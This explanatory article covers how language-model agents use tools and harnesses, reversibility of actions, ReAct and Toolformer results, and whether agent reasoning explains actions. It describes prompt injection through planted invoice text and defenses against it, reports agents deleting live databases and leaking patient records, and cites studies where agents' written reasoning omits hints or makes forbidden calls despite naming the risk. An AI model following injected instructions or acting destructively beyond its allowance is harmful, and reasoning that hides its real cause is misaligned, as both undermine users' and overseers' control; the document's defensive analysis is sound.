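# Language-model agents that reason and act: how they send email, move money and change files, and what injected instructions can then do

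## Language models, tools and agents

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the steps of a task and ordinary software carries them out. Usually, the model writes out its reasoning, requests an action, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has finished. People use agents to write software, answer email and book travel, and have begun to let them spend money. Agents are also vulnerable in a way that plain chatbots mostly are not, because they read a lot of text written by strangers. If that text contains instructions, an agent may follow them, using its user's mailbox or money.

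### How text becomes action

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, writes that such a model "cannot act; it can only produce text". If a person asks a model on its own to email the landlord, it can write the email but not send it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, makes the same distinction for shopping and investing. A model on its own lists products or recommends stocks, while an agent can search the marketplace itself or execute the transaction.

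A language model acts through tools and a harness. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search, a payment or a file edit. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text that gives the tool's name and its arguments (the address, the amount, the file name). The call has no effect until the harness, which is ordinary software around the model, reads it, runs it and returns the result. In Weber's account, the harness holds the functions' code, the addresses of outside services and the credentials, so the model can request an action that requires a password without having the password itself.

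Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, assigns a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. The expense system is a tool, and Anthropic notes that without it the model could read a receipt but not file it. The program that logs in under the employee's account and passes the claim along is part of the harness. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, that rejection is an observation, the result of a tool call that the harness passes to the model for the next step. The model might then stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again.

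The model's context is all the input it receives when it produces its next output. For the expense claim, this includes the employee's request, the employer's standing instructions, the text of the receipts, the steps so far and the rejection just received. The model itself keeps no other record of the task between steps, and the harness assembles the context afresh each time.

Some of that context is untrusted content, meaning text written by neither the user nor the operator (whoever set up the agent, here the employer). The hotel's invoice is untrusted content, and so is any incoming email. "Untrusted" refers to the text's source, not its quality, and nearly all hotel invoices are harmless. But the model receives the invoice as text in the same context as the employee's request.

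An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Weber reports that usage still varies. Some authors call any component that takes a prompt and returns a response an agent, while others require tools, planning, or some control over the order of events. She adopts the first, minimal definition, with or without tools. Anthropic has published two definitions within two months. *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own process instead of following a fixed script. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires only an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This suited the study, which could observe customers' individual tool calls but could not reliably join them into sessions. For questions about email, money and files, the definition has to include tools, because a component without them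 cannot send anything.

The word "harness" is used even more loosely. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, Liu (2026) gives the harness four functions. It stands between the model's output and any outside action, preserves the state of the task between runs of the model, restricts which actions the model may select, and keeps memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. Liu distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, websites and databases the agent works on) and from the platform (the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent). Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, such as a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation.

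The two usages overlap, but they can hide a distinction that matters in practice. Such a rule can be a sentence in the context, which works only as long as the model follows it, or a check in the software, which stops the claim whatever the model writes. Liu's scheme separates the two, with one layer of the harness controlling what information enters the model and another controlling when a proposed action may be carried out.

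### Tools that perceive, reason and act

The standard way of sorting tools comes from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts that January. It divides tools by purpose. Perception tools let a model take in its surroundings, for instance through an internet search or a query to an internal database. Reasoning tools help it work something out, and include calculators, simulations, scratchpads and memory. Action tools affect the environment directly, and include logins, digital wallets, calendars, code execution, phone calls and robotic arms. In the expense example, opening the policy on the shared drive is perception, adding up the receipts is reasoning, and submitting the claim is action.

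Stein used a language model to sort a large collection of public tools into these categories, then had 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning label 100 tools each. They agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time, so the categories are workable, though a fair number of tools are borderline.

The division also appears in ordinary product settings. Anthropic lets users of Claude set a permission for each kind of action. In its example, a person always allows the agent to read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. Approval here means a person's consent to a particular tool call before the harness runs it.

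Action tools differ enormously in breadth, so knowing that an agent has one does not establish how much it can do. Some tools can only send a single cryptocurrency, while a tool that moves the mouse and clicks can do more or less anything a person can do at a computer. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code-execution tool with the right access token. An operator who withholds the email tool but grants the browser may therefore do little to limit what the agent can do.

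NIST's second scheme captures some of this. It classifies tools by what they may do (read only, write within limits, or write freely) and by whether they operate in a trusted or untrusted environment. A coding agent in a trusted repository can write freely among files whose origin the operator knows. A "deep research" agent browses the open internet but only reads. An agent that operates a whole computer can write freely in an untrusted environment, and this is the combination to worry about because the agent can do damage if it reads text that might mislead it.

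### Actions that nobody can take back

Some actions an agent takes with tools are easy to reverse, and others are final. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always roll back by cutting off the most recent text, from the outside world, which it can only partly roll back. After an agent sends an email, for example, the harness can remove every trace of the sending from the agent's context, but the recipient still has the email. An action counts as irreversible if no compensating step exists or if the compensation would be too burdensome. Compensating steps have a precedent in 1980s database theory, where designers split long transactions into steps and gave each one a counter-step to run if something later failed.

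In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for fully reversing an action. The earlier state must have been recorded completely. The person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a message from a public channel can meet the first two conditions but fail the third if people have already read it. They sort actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each on how freely an agent may act.

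| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changed | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded state; no outsider saw the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table, then deleting it | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget |
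| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Delivering a message to outsiders | Never act alone |

Whether an action can be undone depends on circumstances more than the table shows. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich editor (the kind with formatting buttons) came back in none of the three. The labels also depend on judgement. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register marks 115 of 536 tools as irreversible. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and the result matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and was stricter for 67. A single reviewer working from AI suggestions can't establish which label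 is right, but the exercise suggests that people can disagree about whether the same tool's effects are recoverable, particularly over whether an outsider will have noticed the change.

Even a tool that only reads can leak information. Fetching a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and that request can carry information. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of a 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and picked out 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could tie the success to a particular action. A rule that pauses for approval before anything is written would have caught 18. Adding a check on outgoing requests once the agent had read data would have caught all 29, with nine more pauses across 1,209 harmless runs. The result is narrow because all of the improvement comes from treating web reads as possible leaks, but it is a good reason to distrust the label "read-only".

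Irreversible actions are also not always serious. An email to a friend with a typo in it can't be unsent, but it does no harm. A large mistaken payment may harm someone who needed the money that week, even if the bank eventually returns it. An action is consequential if an error in it loses somebody money, data, privacy or reputation, and the worst cases are both consequential and irreversible. Stein points to agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes these incidents to the tools the agents had. A model with the same fault but only reasoning tools could have done no more than mislead its user.

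### From a mock shop to real purchases

An agent can misuse a powerful tool because it is careless or because it follows instructions in a stranger's text. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone has placed in untrusted content and that a model follows as if its user had given it. In the expense example, the instruction would be in the hotel's invoice, and the harness would run any tool calls the model wrote in response.

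Researchers saw early that connecting models to tools could be dangerous. In the ethics statement of *ReAct*, the paper that gave the combination of reasoning and acting its usual name, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) warned that a model connected to outside environments might look up private information or take harmful actions. They dealt with the risk by leaving dangerous actions out of the design. On Wikipedia, their model could search for a page, look up a phrase in it and finish with an answer, but it could not edit. For shopping, they used WebShop, a research imitation of an online store with 1.18 million real products. Yao and colleagues wrote that the models "cannot really buy products" there, and the store's "buy" command only produced a score for how well the chosen product fitted the request.

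That safeguard did not depend on the model behaving well. Even if the model had misread every page and bought the wrong nightstand, nobody would have lost money. Yao and colleagues asked other researchers to consider the dangers before designing more extensive experiments. In late 2026, Google's Gemini can phone businesses and check out with Google Pay for users in the United States (Giret, 2026, *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users’ Behalf*). Meta's Muse agent (Paul, 2026, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*) can send a person's emails, book their travel and sell their car.

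## The loop of reasoning, acting and observing

By 2022, language models could reason in writing or choose actions, but they usually did only one at a time. In chain-of-thought prompting, people gave a model a few worked examples, and it then wrote out intermediate steps before answering a new question. Other researchers had models choose actions in a web browser or for a robot, mostly without written reasoning. *ReAct*, which Yao and colleagues posted in October 2022 and published the following year, combined reasoning and acting. Agents still work this way. The main difference is that developers now train models to do it, whereas Yao and colleagues had to demonstrate it in the prompt.

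### Thoughts that change only the context

At step t, an agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. Its context is the sequence of observations and actions so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). A language-model agent uses the model as its policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action in that context.

An agent that doesn't reason can only choose from a set A of actions the environment allows. In the Wikipedia experiments, A contained only the search, lookup and finish commands. Such an agent does badly when the right action depends on an inference that isn't in the context. In one household game, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

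ReAct enlarges the action set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is language, or any text the model might write. An action âₜ taken from L is a thought. The harness has nothing to run for a thought, so nothing outside the model changes and no observation comes back. The thought is only added to the context, which becomes cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). But the model chooses its next action from π given this longer context, so a thought can make a later payment or email more or less likely. Under this definition, a thought need not be true or be the real reason for the action after it.

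L is unlimited, so a system that started from nothing could hardly learn which sentences are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, which already had a wide command of language. They left its weights unchanged and put a few example runs, written by hand, in the prompt. For question answering, the examples had a thought before every action. For games and shopping, which can take dozens of actions, the examples had only occasional thoughts, and the model decided when to write one.

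### Paying an invoice, step by step

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice, and a user asks an agent to pay it if it matches the purchase order, then file it and reply to confirm. A successful run might go as follows.

| Step | Kind | Content | Change outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observation | The user's request: pay Harrow Lighting's invoice if it matches the purchase order, file it, reply to confirm | None |
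| 2 | Thought | I need the invoice first, and then the order it refers to. | None |
| 3 | Action | Search the mailbox for Harrow Lighting's latest invoice | None |
| 4 | Observation | Invoice 2208: 40 desk lamps, €1,840, order 771, account ending 3096 | None |
| 5 | Action | Open purchase order 771 | None |
| 6 | Observation | 40 desk lamps at €46 each, delivered, unpaid; supplier's account ends 3096 | None |
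| 7 | Thought | 40 × 46 = 1,840. The goods, total and account agree, and nobody has paid yet, so I can pay. | None |
| 8 | Action | Pay €1,840 to the account ending 3096, reference 2208 | Money leaves the account |
| 9 | Observation | The bank has accepted the payment | None |
| 10 | Action | Save the invoice in the "Paid" folder | A new file exists |
| 11 | Observation | The file is saved | None |
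| 12 | Thought | Only the reply is left. It should give the payment reference. | None |
| 13 | Action | Reply to the supplier, confirming payment with reference 2208 | The supplier has an email |
| 14 | Observation | The message has gone out | None |
| 15 | Action | Finish, and tell the user that all three parts are done | None |

The request counts as the first observation because it is the first text in the context. The three thoughts don't change anything in the bank, the folder or the mailbox, but step 7 still matters a great deal because the model uses two documents there to reach a decision. If it misread the order and wrote that the totals agreed when they did not, the wrong payment would probably follow at step 8. A harness that required approval for payments would stop between those two steps, after the model had written down the mistake but before any money left the account.

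The invoice enters the context at step 4, and so would any instruction that someone had planted in it.

### What ReAct achieved in 2022

Yao and colleagues first tested PaLM-540B on two datasets. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining information from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information. The model received only the question or claim and had to find the evidence itself. Its search tool was deliberately weak, returning the first five sentences of a page, so that the model would have to reason about where to look.

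The ReAct paper used six handwritten example runs for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and made baselines by deleting parts of them. Deleting the thoughts left acting alone, deleting the actions and observations left reasoning alone, and deleting all three left only questions and answers. The paper also tested a majority vote over 21 separately reasoned answers, and two combinations of that vote with ReAct.

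| Method | HotpotQA, exact matches (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority of 21 reasoned answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with the vote if it runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, with ReAct if there is no majority | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct scored only about two points higher than acting alone on each test, and it scored lower than reasoning alone on HotpotQA. Combining what the model could look up with what it already knew produced better scores than any of these methods. Systems trained specifically for the two tests scored far higher, at 67.5% and 89.5%.

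The gains were larger on tasks with many steps. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, where a player might have to find a mug, clean it and put it on a shelf. Some games take more than 50 moves. Yao and colleagues used 134 games that were not in the training set. They wrote three example runs for each of the six types of task and formed six prompts from ordered pairs of these. The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of games, and the best acting-only prompt solved 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, solved 37% at its best. ReAct averaged 57% over its six prompts, and even its worst prompt, at 48%, did better than the best results of the other two methods. The six ReAct prompts differed only in which two examples they included and in what order, so the range from 48% to 71% suggests that the examples mattered a good deal.

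The kind of thought also mattered. When Yao and colleagues limited the thoughts to breaking down the current goal and naming the next subgoal, the best prompt solved 53% of the tasks. With these limits, the model often failed to identify when a subgoal was finished or where in a house an object was likely to be.

In WebShop, the imitation store, the agent had to find and buy a product that met every requirement in a customer's request. On 500 requests, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time, and acting alone succeeded 30.1% of the time. An agent trained on 1,012 human shopping runs reached 29.1%, and human experts reached 59.6%. The experts looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

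### How the runs failed

To find out why ReAct lost to reasoning alone on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 runs by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each method. They found that looking things up had made the model more truthful. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures under reasoning alone and none under ReAct. Among correct answers, 14% of those from reasoning alone relied on something invented, compared with 6% for ReAct.

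Alternating reasoning with actions also made the model less flexible. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% when the model reasoned without acting. In one frequent error, the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions and could not work out what else to do. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because their decoding method always chose the most likely next word, but they did not test this. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to form a new plan. Most of the rest were correct answers that did not match the expected wording.

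An agent stuck repeating Wikipedia searches only wastes time, but in the invoice example, repeating the action at step 8 would pay the supplier twice unless the bank or the harness rejected the duplicate.

In an experiment that anticipated later practice, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 runs in which ReAct had reached the correct answer, because writing out thousands of examples by hand would have been too much work. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, which changes its weights. ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods when the smaller models had only examples in the prompt, but the best after fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these runs beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. Fine-tuning on reasoning or answers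 alone was much less effective. Yao and colleagues thought this was because an answer teaches the model a fact it may misremember, while a ReAct run teaches it how to look facts up.

### The critique of the examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), three researchers at Arizona State University, challenged the ALFWorld result in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They argued that ReAct's success had little to do with the thoughts and came from how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the game being played. In the original experiment, the prompt for a task that involved heating something always included two examples of heating something. The peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop, more models and a comparison with acting alone.

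They changed only the examples. In one variation, they gathered all the thoughts into a single plan at the start of each example, so that the model planned before acting. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. In a third, they kept the thoughts but took both examples from a different type of task. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games that each model solved.

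| Model | Acting alone | ReAct | Plan first | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

The most damaging results are in the last column. Every model solved almost no games when it had no example of the right type of task, even though the types share up to 80% of their actions by Bhambri and colleagues' count. When GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and had to do it with two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Replacing some of the object names in the examples with synonyms ("cupboard" for "cabinet") cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude did much better with the same change.

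The problem may not lie with ReAct, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when it planned first and both examples came from another task. These models seem to have depended on examples that closely matched the task, whether they reasoned before acting or between actions.

The evidence against the thoughts themselves is weaker. GPT-4 solved far more games by acting alone (70%) than with ReAct (26.7%), but Claude did better with thoughts than without them, and much worse with placebo thoughts, so their content apparently mattered to at least one model. The plan-first variation still includes reasoning, so its success is stronger evidence against interleaving thoughts with actions than against thinking at all. GPT-4 and Claude also played only 60 games per condition, so Claude's drop from 56.6% to 50% amounts to four games.

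GPT-4o solved no ALFWorld games under any method, because it kept adding justifications to its actions and the game could not parse them. On WebShop, every method scored in single digits with every model, so it is hard to tell the methods apart.

### Training models to reason between tool calls

Developers today do not usually have to show a model how to alternate thoughts and actions, because the model has learned this in training. Even models that already reason at length need that training. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), researchers gave such models a tool for running Python code. Over 400 attempts at hard mathematics problems, the models made almost no tool calls and kept reasoning in words.

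The AI company MiniMax describes the usual remedy in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on its open models. Training for agent work has two stages. In the first, MiniMax has models produce many runs that mix reasoning, tool calls and observations, keeps the runs that score well, and fine-tunes the new model on them. Yao and colleagues did something similar with their 3,000 runs, but MiniMax does it on a much larger scale and across coding, office work and conversation.

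The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes whatever led to high rewards more likely. MiniMax treats the model as the policy and everything else, including the harness, as the environment. The state is the current context, and an action is one complete output of the model, which may contain reasoning, a tool call or both. Steps 7 and 8 of the invoice run, a thought and a payment, are two actions in Yao and colleagues' notation but can be one in MiniMax's, in which case the same reward applies to the words of the thought and to the payment.

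The reward at each step is a weighted sum, rₜ = α·rₜ(process) + β·rₜ(speed) + rₜ(performance). The process term penalises badly formed tool calls and mixed languages, and rewards well-structured intermediate reasoning. The speed term rewards runs that finish sooner than a reference time, and the performance term depends on whether the agent did the task. To judge a step, MiniMax adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run and subtracts a baseline. If the result is positive, training makes that output more likely in that context. MiniMax lists no term for whether the reasoning explains the action, so training can make a thought more likely because it came before success, even if it didn't contribute to that success.

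Long runs make it difficult to tell which steps deserve the credit. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, worked on this with the same two benchmarks that Yao and colleagues had used, ALFWorld and WebShop. Their reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The standard method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Each attempt k receives an advantage

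A⁽ᵏ⁾ = (R⁽ᵏ⁾ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε),

where R⁽ᵏ⁾ is its reward, std is the standard deviation across the group and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every action in an attempt receives the same number, so training rewards a pointless detour in a successful run as much as the decisive move. If all eight attempts fail, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing.

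Du and colleagues start the agent a few actions before the end of a run known to succeed. Once it can reliably finish from there, they move the starting point back in stages until the agent starts from the beginning and explores for itself. They also score the opening moves of an attempt separately from its continuation. They try two continuations from each point that the opening moves reach. The opening gets credit according to how often the continuations from that point succeed, and each continuation gets credit for doing better than the other.

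Du and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, as their base model. With ReAct prompting, it solved 31.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 19.5% of WebShop tasks. Trained with GRPO, it reached 77.6% and 66.1%, and with their method, 96.1% and 82.6%. They took the comparison figures from earlier papers, so small differences mean little, but these differences are not small. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model from 2025, solved 60.3% and 35.9% through prompting alone.

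### How much of the critique still applies

Models that have learned the loop in training do not need similar examples in the prompt, such as two of heating a potato before they can heat an egg. The 2024 critique therefore describes a way of building agents that developers have mostly stopped using. Its main concern, that success depends on how closely the examples resemble the test, still applies to some extent, but the similarity is now in the training data, where it is harder to see. Du and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same two benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop, so a score of 96.1% shows that it learned to play that game, but not that it would handle an unfamiliar expense system equally well. MiniMax tries to reduce this dependence by training on many kinds of task and many different harnesses.

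Du and colleagues' results also do not show that the thoughts were necessary, because they did not train a version that acted without them. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) directly compares acting with and without reasoning. It uses Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive and leave locked files alone. From time to time, a background job flipped a file's lock and announced which file it was, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the history in its context, but only by combining several events.

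When Qwen3-8B did not reason first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule by targeting a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

Mouseli and Moayedi also ran something very like the placebo test. They took 400 saved decision points and changed only the text before the command. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 21 of 43 attempts with no reasoning and in 3 of 52 with its own reasoning. A row of dots the same length as its usual reasoning made no real difference compared with no reasoning (27 of 58), and fluent reasoning about a different history did not help either. Even with a correct table of every lock, the model broke the rule in 32 of 101 attempts, so apparently it needed not only to know the facts but also to work out what they implied for its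 next command.

This is strong evidence against applying the placebo result to newer models, at least for tasks where the agent must keep track of something that changes. The experiment covers only two models from one developer and a handful of files, but it resembles the invoice task more than a search for a pepper shaker does. Whether the agent should pay an invoice depends on documents it has just read and on whether somebody has paid in the meantime.

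Developers also have to decide whether to keep old thoughts in the context. MiniMax keeps them and reports consistent gains, the largest in software engineering and long web searches. Mouseli and Moayedi found almost no benefit in runs of eight steps, as long as the model reasoned afresh each time. But in runs of sixteen steps, keeping the full reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. The two findings are compatible if old thoughts become useful as a task gets longer.

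Old thoughts can also go out of date. When a note in the context correctly called a file unlocked and a later event locked it, Qwen3-8B without fresh reasoning still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases. Fresh reasoning reduced this to 21, which is still not safe. Similarly, an agent that noted on Monday that an invoice was unpaid could pay it on Tuesday even if someone had paid it in the meantime.

### Whether the reasoning explains the action

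Yao and colleagues hoped that people could understand an agent's decisions by reading its thoughts, and correct the agent by editing those thoughts. In one failed ALFWorld run, they deleted an invented sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then succeeded. Mouseli and Moayedi tested the idea more systematically by swapping the reasoning between paired histories that differed only in whether a certain file was locked.

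When the file was locked and Qwen3-8B wrote its own reasoning, it did not move the file in any of 114 pairs. When that reasoning was replaced with what it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of them. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the actual history altered whether it moved the file in at most two pairs. The reasoning text therefore influenced the action, even when it contradicted the evidence in the context. Changing only the sentences about the lock in the reasoning altered the move in just one pair. The model seems to have followed the plan in its reasoning more than the facts stated there.

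Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way when the lock had never changed, but when an event had switched the lock since the start, swapping the reasoning made little difference to what it did. *Project Ariadne* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate and its final answer barely changed. They conclude that the reasoning was a justification after the fact. The results probably differ because the model had learned the answer about the climate in training and didn't need to work it out, whereas nothing in training could tell a model which file was locked. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents' stated plans and reasons for using tools did not determine the outcome.

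Reasoning can also influence an action yet leave out something important. In tests that *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites, researchers added hints to questions, and models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning less than 20% of the time. Someone reading that reasoning would usually have seen plausible steps towards the answer but not the hint that prompted it. This is a serious problem for an agent that reads other people's documents, because a sentence in an invoice could affect a payment without appearing in the agent's reasoning.

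The written reasoning is therefore often useful evidence of why an agent acted, but not a reliable account. It is most informative when the agent has to work something out from what it has just read, and when the trace contains a mistake that someone can catch before the harness runs the call. An agent may also name a risk in its reasoning and make the forbidden tool call anyway, and *Mind the GAP* has a category for such runs. In the invoice example, a written thought that the totals agree is a reason to expect a payment, but a check that protects the money has to compare the invoice with the order directly.

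## Calling a tool, from training to execution

To use a tool, a model has to know how to write a call and when a call is worth making. In ReAct, handwritten examples in the prompt showed the model both. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a model learn them largely for itself, by trying calls on ordinary web text and keeping the ones that helped. Developers now train agents differently, but Toolformer illustrates what a tool call consists of, and why a method that worked for calculators could not have produced an agent that pays invoices.

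### Learning which calls help

Schick and colleagues started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator, a calendar that returned the date, and a translator into English. They wrote a handful of example calls for each tool. They then used GPT-J to generate the rest of its own training data in three steps, and fine-tuned it in a fourth.

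Schick and colleagues used a prompt containing the examples to have GPT-J insert tool calls into a web document. For each position in the text, the model gave a probability that a call would start there. The researchers usually kept the five most likely positions with a probability above 5%, and sampled up to five calls at each.

**Executing.** They ran every one of these calls and recorded the results.

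**Filtering.** They kept a call only if its result made the text after it easier to predict. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the document's tokens (words or pieces of words), cᵢ a call at position i, rᵢ its result, and e(cᵢ, rᵢ) the two written out as text. If some text z comes before the document, the model's loss from position i onwards is

Lᵢ(z) = −Σⱼ₌ᵢⁿ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to the token that really comes next. The loss is low when the model predicts well. The weights w fall from 1/3 on the first token to 1/15 on the fifth and are zero after that, so a result has to help almost immediately. The filter compares two losses:

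L⁺ = Lᵢ(e(cᵢ, rᵢ))

L⁻ = min(Lᵢ(ε), Lᵢ(e(cᵢ, ε)))

Here ε is empty text. L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The second is there because a question can give something away by itself. A question about the length of the Nile suggests that a length is coming, even if nobody answers it. A call survives if

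L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f,

and the threshold τ_f was normally 1.0. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1.0 means that the result multiplied the probability of the next few tokens by about 2.7, on a weighted geometric average. Three of the scores that Schick and colleagues published show how this works.

| Text | Call | Result | L⁻ − L⁺ | At τ_f = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence giving the Nile's length | Ask how long the Nile is | 6,853 km | 2.08 | Kept |
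| An advert for a "fast train to success" | Search Wikipedia for the phrase | A passage about a hit single from 1971 | 0.92 | Dropped |
| A report on 85 patients, 23% of a group | Divide 85 by 23 | 3.70 | −0.02 | Dropped |

The Nile result made the following tokens about eight times as probable, since the document went on to give the same figure. The division was a mistake, because 23 was a percentage, and its result made the next words very slightly harder to predict. The search returned a passage about a song that had nothing to do with the advert, yet the passage lowered the loss by almost enough to meet the threshold.

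The filter measures usefulness only indirectly, through prediction. It dropped at least one call that Schick and colleagues considered useful, a check of the date in April just before the words "Easter Egg Hunt", which scored 0.33. For the calculator and the translator, they lowered the threshold to 0.5 because so few calls passed, and even then more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. They saw some value in the bad calls that passed the filter, because a model trained on some useless results may learn not to follow every result blindly.

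**Fine-tuning.** Finally, they inserted the surviving calls and results into the original documents, just before the words that the results had helped to predict, and continued training GPT-J on the expanded documents. When the finished model wrote a call, a very small software harness interrupted it where the result should come, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue.

### What Toolformer could do in 2023

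The main comparison was with the original GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large and was not trained to follow instructions. T-REx consists of factual statements with a missing word, ASDiv of arithmetic word problems, and TriviaQA of trivia questions. The table gives the percentage each model got right.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer without calls | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
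| ASDiv | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

Most of the gain on T-REx and ASDiv came from the tool calls and disappeared when Schick and colleagues blocked them. On T-REx, the model called the question-answering system for nearly every item. That system was a language model fine-tuned to answer factual questions, which makes Toolformer's win over GPT-3 a little less surprising. Schick and colleagues switched off the question-answering system for TriviaQA because it would have made the test trivial, so the model had to rely on Wikipedia search. The search engine often returned poor matches, and Toolformer had no way to reword a query and try again.

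The model was also worse at deciding when to call a tool than its scores suggest. Under ordinary decoding, which picks the most likely next token, it made a call on 40.3% of T-REx items, and these tended to be the ones it would otherwise have got wrong. Schick and colleagues got better scores by forcing a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely. This raised the share to 98.1%, but the model no longer distinguished well between items that needed a tool and those that did not.

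Toolformer couldn't chain calls, using the result of one as the input to another. GPT-J had generated the calls for each tool independently, so the training data contained no examples of chaining. In the tests, Schick and colleagues also allowed at most one call per input, to stop the model from calling tools endlessly. The invoice run in the previous section requires chaining, because it takes five tool calls and the payment depends on what the first two return.

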